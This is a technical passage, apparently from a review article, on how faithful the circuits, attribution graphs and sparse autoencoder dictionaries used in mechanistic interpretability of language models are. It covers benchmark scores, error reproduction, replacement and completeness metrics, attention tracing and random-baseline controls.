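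On IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75, compared with 0.03 for the gradient method EAP-IG, the best on average. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they contained the whole model would also get about 0.75, because the two largest sizes measured are 50 and 100 percent. Because large circuits dominate the score, a method whose circuits recovered nothing with 2 percent of the connections and everything with 5 percent would still get about 0.03. The score is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't show how small a faithful circuit can be.

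Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit. The best method ranked a connection inside the circuit above one outside it 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a follow-up competition, reports further gains from combining methods and from filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

Another part of MIB involves finding the activations that hold a particular concept, such as the carried 1 in addition. For this part, the researchers dropped every prompt that the model got wrong. This makes the test cleaner, but the result can't explain why the model makes mistakes.

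### Whether a circuit makes the model's mistakes

An explanation of a model's behaviour should also cover the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared each circuit's answer with the model's, and reported agreement separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. A circuit matched an error only if it gave the same wrong answer.

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. The researchers tested four circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 of the prompts it got right. One was Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the others came from the automated methods EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge Pruning. ACDC goes through the connections one at a time and removes each one if doing so barely changes the output. Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep.

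| Circuit | Ablation | Faithfulness | Correct answers matched | Errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| | Resampling | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | Mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| | Resampling | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | Mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| | Resampling | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
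| Edge Pruning, 256 to 268 connections | Mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| | Resampling | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Overall agreement would hide the problem because errors are so rare. For the 26 heads under mean ablation, the calculation is:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 99,116 | 884 | 100,000 |
| Circuit gives the same answer | 98,620 | 134 | 98,754 |

The circuit agrees with the model on 98.8 percent of prompts but reproduces only 15 percent of the model's errors. A rule that always gave the right name would agree with the model on 99.1 percent of prompts and reproduce none of its errors. Because there are only two names to choose from, the circuit gives the right answer whenever it fails to reproduce one of the model's errors. It is therefore right on 99.4 percent of prompts, slightly more than the model's 99.1 percent.

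The number of errors depends on how researchers score the answers. Zhang and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, compared only the two names. When Mueller and colleagues let GPT-2 small produce any word, it was right 92 percent of the time, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 percent for its own run. A circuit could explain how the model chooses between the two names without explaining why it sometimes produces neither.

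The three automated methods chose circuits by how closely they matched the model's full output, whether or not the answer was right, so the scoring can't explain why the circuits matched right answers better than wrong ones. The rarity of wrong answers explains only part of the gap. On the harder ARC questions, Gemma 2 2B got 38.4 percent of the examples used to find the circuit wrong. Even so, the circuit with 1 percent of the connections matched 80.3 percent of the model's correct answers and 54.4 percent of its wrong ones.

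In a separate IOI experiment with ACDC, Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on errors to half of the total. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent.

Not every circuit shows this gap. On a task about documenting Python functions, an EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4 percent of errors and 65.6 percent of correct answers under mean ablation. A gap can also be small because the circuit matches correct answers poorly. For a hand-built circuit on the same task, switching from mean ablation to resampling narrowed the gap from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1 to 47.2 percent.

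### Close decisions

The model's errors may be hard for a circuit to reproduce because many of them are close decisions. A tiny inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the choice if the model's logit for the wrong name is only 0.1 higher than for the right one, whereas a circuit can be quite inaccurate and still match the model's choice if the right name leads by 4.

Zhang and colleagues controlled for this by pairing each error with a correct answer that had a similar margin between the model's top two choices, within 0.1 logits. For the 26 heads under mean ablation, the gap fell only slightly, from 84.3 to 80.1 points. Under resampling, it fell from 50.5 to 31.3 points for the same heads and from 46.4 to 21.6 for EAP-IG. All the IOI gaps stayed positive, so close decisions explain only part of the difference.

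Margins explain much more on some ARC questions. With 2 percent of the connections, the circuit for Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 80.0 percent of the model's correct answers on the harder questions, but only 46.7 percent of the correct answers with margins similar to those of the errors. It reproduced 54.9 percent of the errors. In this case the circuit is bad at reproducing close decisions, whether the model is right or wrong. But for Gemma on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points between correct answers and errors remained at several circuit sizes after matching by margin.

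### Restoring heads that the circuit left out

To find what the IOI circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues searched for heads that, when restored, would reproduce more of the model's errors without losing many correct answers. They added 63 head-position pairs to the original 26, then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts. The model got 225 of these prompts wrong.

| | Original circuit | Enlarged circuit |
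|---|---|---|
| Errors matched | 14.2% (32 of 225) | 75.1% (169 of 225) |
| Correct answers matched | 99.34% | 98.93% |

The enlarged circuit matched 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers, so overall agreement rose by only 31 prompts in 26,000 and barely reflected the improvement on errors.

The researchers tested whether simply adding components or favouring the repeated name could explain the rise in error agreement. Random additions of the same structure matched between 17 and 41 percent of errors. Raising the repeated name's score on every prompt until agreement on correct answers fell to the same level matched only 20 percent. The added heads therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong. The improvement also held under resampling, where error agreement rose from 40.9 to 60.9 percent.

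Some of that information comes from the object in the sentence, which plays no part in the published three-step procedure. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model answers "Courtney" instead of "Sara". The researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from the word "snack". This corrected 107 of the 137 newly matched errors. When they also held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore often affects the answer by changing the signal that steers the name movers away from the repeated name. The experiment doesn't show which property of the object matters.

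The enlarged circuit has more than three times as many pairs of a head and a position, and it still misses a quarter of the errors. In a check on 5,200 prompts, its agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point the researchers had been willing to accept.

### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A circuit can be necessary for a task simply because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani studied this in five models on six tasks, including IOI, addition and Boolean logic. For each prompt, they selected the 10 percent of components with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its prompts.

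They first measured reuse, the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. They then measured necessity by setting the task circuit to zero and comparing the damage with that from removing a random set of the same size and mix of component types:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

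Suppose the intact model is right 80 percent of the time, and its accuracy falls to 20 percent without the circuit and 60 percent without the random set. The necessity is the 40-point difference between those two results divided by the intact accuracy of 80, or 50 percent. The raw fall of 60 points would overstate the circuit's importance, because removing any set of that size lowers accuracy somewhat. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks had clearly positive necessity on every task except Boolean logic.

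Specificity compares how much removing a task's own circuit harms performance on that task with the average harm from removing the other tasks' circuits. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 59 points on average, the specificity gap is 1 point. The table gives the median reuse and the specificity gap for both attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

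| Components | Method | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

When circuits are made up of heads and blocks, removing another task's circuit reduces performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. Circuits of neurons are much more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recur from one prompt to the next, so a list of them barely describes how the model does the task in general. IOI was an exception to this specificity, since removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. That result is consistent with attention heads mostly carrying out the task.

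MLP blocks account for much of the overlap. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to whatever was relevant to the task. These 17 components may do work that every task needs, like the MLP blocks that Wang and colleagues left running.

Li and Subramani also removed only the components in one task's circuit that were not in another's. Even this usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. The exception was addition, which lost 95 percent of its accuracy when they removed the components specific to it, while the other tasks lost 25 percent.

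Learned features did not combine the advantages of both levels. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent. The circuit found also depends on the discovery method. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits overlap by only 0.23 at the level of heads and blocks and by 0.16 at the level of neurons.

### Variants of one task

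Even "the same task" may involve several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first showed that a faithful circuit can be a mixture of mechanisms. They gave Llama 3.1 8B addition problems and a task they call entity binding, in which the model must recall which object is in a named box. They used prompts from one task, or an equal mixture of both, to find circuits containing 5 percent of the model's connections.

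| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two rows suggest that the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks, yet the circuit from the mixture is faithful to both. Almost all of its connections also appear in at least one of the single-task circuits. A researcher who mistook the mixture for a single task could not tell from the faithfulness score that it contained two mechanisms.

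Rai and colleagues then varied four tasks in ways that kept the rule for the right answer the same. In IOI, for example, they used three people instead of two, the passive voice instead of the active, or single letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on another variant. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the one found for that second variant by more than sampling noise could explain.

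The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants in three models, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. Transfer in one direction can mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplied 101 of the pairs. For IOI, 3 of 21 pairs transferred in both directions and 4 in neither. All 9 pairs for a task of continuing repeated sequences transferred in both directions.

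Some of the failures were large. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on questions about the first object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A faithfulness score for entity binding could therefore be high or low depending on which positions the researchers included.

The researchers suggest grouping prompts by their attribution scores before looking for a circuit, then finding a separate circuit for each group. For the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, this grouping put most examples of the two variants in different groups. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits did not consistently separate the variants better than circuits from random groups.

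## Measuring how much of a single answer an attribution graph explains

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features active when a model gives one answer to one prompt, and of their effects on each other. Because it explains only one answer, it avoids a problem with circuits for whole tasks, which can mix several mechanisms without anyone noticing. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the version that most later work builds on, and tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model.

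The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), gives a typical example. Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to raise the logit for "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to "Austin".

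### Replacing the MLP blocks

An MLP block's output doesn't change in proportion to its input, so it is hard to divide one feature's effect on another into separate contributions when the signal passes through a block. The method gets round this by replacing the blocks with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). An ordinary transcoder imitates one block. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and of every later block. If $a^k$ holds the feature activations at layer $k$, the CLT's estimate of the output of block $\ell$ is

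$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^k$$

where the matrices $W^{k \to \ell}$ are learned. Training uses the same two kinds of penalty as for a sparse autoencoder.

Replacing every block with the CLT gives the replacement model. Running it is a demanding test because each layer receives slightly wrong input from the layers before it, so errors build up. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model (10 million features), the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of the test prompts, even though the dictionary's reconstruction error averaged only about 11.5 percent. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence, which leaves out the easiest ones.

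### Making the match exact on one prompt

A stand-in that gives a different answer from the original model half the time is a poor basis for explaining it, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They add an error node at each layer and position to supply whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct there. They also freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on each earlier one) and the normalisation scales at their values in the original model on that prompt.

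The local replacement model then reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are right. A dictionary whose features never fired would match just as well, because the error nodes would supply everything. Freezing attention and normalisation makes the effects of features on each other linear. It doesn't change the output, since the frozen values are the ones the model used.

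*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match also holds for only one prompt, because the error terms are specific to that prompt. Suppose a block outputs 5 and the features reconstruct 4, so the error node adds 1. On another prompt, the block might output 3 while the features still reconstruct 4. Adding the old error of 1 would give 5, which is further from 3 than the uncorrected 4.

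### From edges to influence

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely next tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a fixed weight:

$$e_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, the edge between them is 2. All the edges into the "Texas" feature add up to its input, before applying the threshold that determines whether it fires. This sum is also exact only because of how the researchers built the local model.

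Most sources also act through longer paths, as Dallas does through Texas. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, with targets as rows and sources as columns, then $A^2$ holds the strengths of all two-step paths, $A^3$ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix adds them up:

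$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Because influence is calculated from absolute values, it is not a share of the logit. If a node gets +3 from features and −1 from an error node, the error counts as 25 percent of the node's input, even though it offsets part of the features' contribution. Ameisen and colleagues also mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero, which would make the error count as 0 percent.

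### The replacement and completeness scores

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give clear definitions of the two scores that Ameisen and colleagues introduced. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens without involving an error node. Every path that doesn't begin at a token begins at an error node, so for an output $o$ it is

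$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{tokens}} B_{oe}$$

The completeness score asks, for each node, what share of its direct input comes from something other than an error node. It averages these shares, giving each node a weight $I_t$ equal to its influence on the output:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t \left(1 - \sum_{r\,\in\,\text{errors}} A_{tr}\right)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

The output has a weight of 1. In an example graph with one feature, the output gets 0.8 of its input from the feature and 0.2 from an error node. The feature gets half its input from the prompt and half from another error node.

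| Path to the output | Influence |
|---|---|
| Prompt, then feature | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Error, then feature | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Error directly | 0.2 |

The replacement score is 0.40. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and a share of 0.8, and the feature has a weight of 0.8 and a share of 0.5:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.8} \approx 0.67$$

This calculation leaves out the prompt and the error nodes, because they have no inputs to account for. A program that counted them as free of error would report 0.79 for the same graph, so scores from different programs are comparable only if the programs treat these nodes the same way.

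Completeness is the more lenient score because it counts each step separately, whereas replacement counts only paths that are free of error at every step. If features supply 80 percent of the input at every step, completeness stays at 0.80 however long the paths are, but replacement falls to 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four. This explains most of the difference between the two scores in Ameisen and colleagues' example, in which the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone".

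| Dictionary of 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs are almost equally complete, but the one built from separate transcoders scores far lower on replacement. In another example, paths averaged 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT. Raising each completeness score to the power of the matching path length gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for the separate transcoders, close to the replacement scores in the table.

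### What the scores don't count

A high score means that features carry the influence, whether or not anyone understands them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes graphs made from a model's own MLP neurons. If such a graph includes all the neurons, it leaves nothing unreconstructed and has a replacement score of 1.0, even before anyone has labelled a neuron. The score is informative only alongside the number of active units and some evidence that their labels are right.

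Zhuo and colleagues' results also show how much the number of active features matters. They trained four CLTs on the open model Qwen3-8B-Base, each limiting that number differently, and averaged the scores over 100 prompts.

| Limit on active features | Active per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned threshold for each feature | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
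| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| One total for a whole batch of text | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| One total for each token, shared across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The first CLT reconstructs the activations worst but has the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid the error nodes. Completeness scores are nearly the same for all four.

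The choice of prompts also affects the averages. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts whose next token the model predicted correctly, so the averages don't cover graphs for wrong answers. They also dropped prompts in which the right token had already appeared. This removes trivial predictions, but also cases where the model copies an earlier word, which are among those that attribution graphs explain worst.

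### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for 80 percent of that influence. They then prune the edges in a similar way, with a threshold of 98 percent. This pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and leaves one edge in 500. They chose both thresholds by hand and describe them as arbitrary.

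To score a pruned graph, they count every removed node as an error. For one prompt, which asks the model to finish an acronym, completeness fell as follows:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The graph has less than a quarter as many nodes at the default setting as at 95 percent, but it accounts for 0.17 less of the direct input to its important nodes. A paper that prints the pruned graph but reports the full graph's score therefore overstates how much the printed graph covers.

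The diagrams in the two 2025 papers are simpler still. The researchers group related features by hand and show only the groups they consider most interesting. They chose not to score these diagrams because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that indicate that a prompt is about mathematics. Neuronpedia does score hand-made groupings, and calls the scores "completeness" and "replacement". As *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains, Neuronpedia's versions of these scores count only influence through the features that a user has grouped. A Neuronpedia score of 0.6 therefore means something different from a score of 0.6 for an unpruned graph.

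### Whether the original model works the same way

A replacement model could produce the same activations as the original model through different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues call the degree to which the two models share mechanisms "mechanistic faithfulness". They test it by changing a feature and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions.

In the Dallas example, suppressing the Dallas features in the original model weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital mostly unchanged, as the graph predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento". They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring these effects, which makes the result more convincing.

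These tests are lenient in other ways. The researchers usually change a whole group of features together, try several ranges of layers and report the range with the largest effect. Setting features to zero is often not enough to change the answer, so they use negative values that the features never reach on their own. Some agreement is also guaranteed, because the researchers hold attention fixed and fix the MLP outputs within the range of layers they alter. A feature's direct effects inside that range must therefore match the graph, so the test is informative only about the later, indirect effects.

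For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. They compared the graph's estimate of each feature's influence on later features with the actual change in those features' activations, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Few pairs had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect. But the guaranteed agreement probably raises the correlation, since each ablation covered a range of three layers. The correlation also reflects only the size of effects, not their direction, because influence has no sign.

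The whole local replacement model did less well. When the researchers made the same change in it and in the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The normalised squared difference between the effects was about 0.4. These discrepancies grew substantially from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects. The researchers suspect the frozen normalisation scales, because in the original model these scales adjust when the activations grow. A graph is therefore a better guide to a feature's effects a few layers later than to its effects at the other end of the model.

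Larger dictionaries improved the replacement and completeness scores but made the direction of the effects slightly less faithful and their size much less faithful, so a better score does not guarantee a more faithful graph.

The CLT's short paths, which help its replacement score so much, carry a similar risk. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT reduced them to features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it hides the Copenhagen and Denmark features that Ameisen and colleagues also saw reinforcing each other across layers. If the original model works that way, the CLT graph is unfaithful. Zhuo and colleagues found a related pattern in Qwen3, where their best CLT used an average of only 0.9 active features in the last layer, partly because features in earlier layers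 were already helping to reconstruct later layers.

### What the graphs leave out

Because the researchers freeze the attention patterns, a graph can show what information moved between two positions but not why the model moved it. For example, Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt". When Claude answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question, but doesn't show how the model identified option B as correct. These gaps don't lower either score, because frozen attention doesn't create an error node.

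The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity is sometimes an important part of the explanation. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default until a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know what suppressed these features, but the graph doesn't show them. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

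In other cases, the features that matter are missing from the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for malware in a request written with scrambled capitals and misspellings, and Claude refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The dictionary's training data included little text like this. A reader could at least detect this problem from the scores, unlike in the cases that depend on attention.

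### How often a graph is useful

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they say this is hard to quantify precisely. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so the estimate doesn't imply that the method would work on a quarter of ordinary requests.

The case studies in the paper come from the successful quarter. Even in these, the researchers think they describe only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The paper's best-known finding is that Claude can choose a rhyming word before starting the line that ends with it. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Claude may not have planned, or the dictionary may have had no feature for the word.

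### Adding attention to the graphs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, tackled the missing attention patterns four months later. A head decides how strongly to attend from one position to another by multiplying the vectors at the two positions through a matrix. If $W$ is that matrix and features with directions $v_i$ and $u_j$ are active at the two positions, with strengths $a_i$ and $b_j$, most of the score is a sum over pairs of features:

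$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, (v_i^\top W u_j)$$

The rest comes from constant terms and from the part of each vector that the features don't capture. Researchers can sort the pairs by size to see which contributed most to the head's attention. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" forward attended to features for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what these heads read at "Sally", Claude predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to get this effect, probably because other heads compensate when only a few are changed. On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features that mark a correct answer. Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully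 trace how Claude determined which answer to mark as correct, because error nodes hid some of the inputs.

These additions have drawbacks. The number of paths through successive heads grows exponentially with the distance between two features, so Kamath and colleagues replaced the CLT with a sparse autoencoder at every layer, which makes each edge span only one layer. But effects that pass through the MLP blocks are no longer linear, and may be specific to the prompt. The method also explains the score for only one position at a time, while a head's attention pattern depends on how the scores at all positions compare.

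Explaining attention remains difficult. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (February 2026), Lee, Belinkov and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. They proposed splitting the space in which an attention head compares positions into a few interpretable parts. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends circuit tracing to an image generator, freezes attention as the original method did.

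Another approach is to train a model whose attention is easier to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions accounted for 90 percent of the attribution after GPT-2 was trained further to make its attention sparse. The comparison used ten pruned graphs. This result shows that the retrained model is easier to trace, but it doesn't help with tracing the original model.

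### What the open replications found

Other groups soon reproduced the method on small open models. They recovered many of the original findings, but their graphs again had uninterpretable nodes and gaps, and often had too many error nodes to trace the important paths. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with colleagues from five organisations, reviewed this work in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025). By then people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, and researchers could build their own with free software. *CLT-Forge* (2026) has since added a library that also trains the transcoders.

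Measures of a replacement model's quality can conflict. In one experiment on GPT-2, researchers trained the transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, meaning the graphs attributed a little less of the influence to features.

The review compares a graph to an execution trace, the record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Some researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, but graphs of the same task show separate features for particular combinations of digits. Transcoders can match a model's answers and still break up a structure like the helix, because training rewards them for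 preserving information but not its geometry.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compared a graph with an earlier explanation of the same behaviour. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced this behaviour to neurons that, whatever the starting year, raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones. Goodfire's CLT had features that respond to large numbers and later dates, but their effects differed from those of the neurons. The feature with the strongest effect on "18" promoted high numbers with little regard to the starting year, so it would promote 62 even if the war began in 1790. Another feature affected the output only when the starting year was between 6 and 14.

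Goodfire chose these features from the graph of the 1711 prompt alone. A feature that works only for starting years near 11 could be important in that graph but absent from the graph for 1750. Goodfire also measured each feature's direct effect separately, so several features together might still produce the pattern that the neurons show.

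## Checking roles and coverage figures against controls

A control repeats an analysis in a case where it ought to fail. Researchers use it to check whether they would have got the same result if there had been nothing to find, or if their explanation had been wrong. For example, they can swap the descriptions of two features, or remove a random set of heads and compare the effect with that of removing a circuit. Controls are most needed for dictionaries of learned features, because nobody has a list of a real model's features to check a dictionary against.

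### Dictionaries tested on known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues began with artificial activations built from features they knew. They made 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE on this data and gave each one the correct number of features and the correct number active, two numbers that researchers don't know for a real model.

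When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation, recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent.

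In the second version, the SAEs found almost only the common features. The most common 9 percent of features produce about 59 percent of all firings in this data, so a dictionary can explain most of the variance without the rest. That can't explain the result in the first version, where all features were equally common. But 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space can be combined in many ways to approximate an activation, and most of those ways use the wrong directions.

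Real features are correlated, but those in the test were independent, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated it on data with correlated and hierarchical features from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). With 20 features active, BatchTopK explained 80 percent of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest match was only 0.32. TopK did better, explaining 90 percent with an average similarity of 0.64. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound because its activations are sums of feature directions, so an SAE that fails on them is unlikely to succeed on a language model. Success on the benchmark is less informative, and TopK had no comparable advantage when Korznikov and colleagues moved to real activations.

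### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with versions that could learn only some of their parts. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. The researchers tried three restrictions:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay random while the encoder learns;
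- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points;
- a frozen encoder, in which the pattern each feature responds to stays random, and only its threshold and direction can change.

They scored the dictionaries on several standard tests. In probing, they pick the single feature that best separates texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. In editing, they try to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. These are the results for BatchTopK dictionaries of 73,728 features, with 160 active per token, in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

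| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On interpretability, measured with a detection test, the trained dictionary scored 0.90 and the best restricted one 0.87.

According to the paper's summary, the restricted dictionaries matched trained ones on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different restricted dictionaries, and neither did well on both tests. The gaps are often small, but across three layers in two models, trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

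Some of the close results on editing come from a test with little signal. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained dictionary. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5.

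The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that point, whereas two unrelated directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any starting point, which is correct but doesn't rule out this partial alignment. Their stricter version, with a minimum similarity of 0.95, is more convincing. Its dictionary explained only 69 percent of the variance but still scored 0.68 on editing and 0.64 on probing.

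A score of 0.90 for interpretability is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features, since directions tied to random starting points can reach 0.87. The experiment doesn't show that trained dictionaries fail to find them. The description test depends only on when a feature fires, and the encoder can still learn that when the decoder is frozen. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

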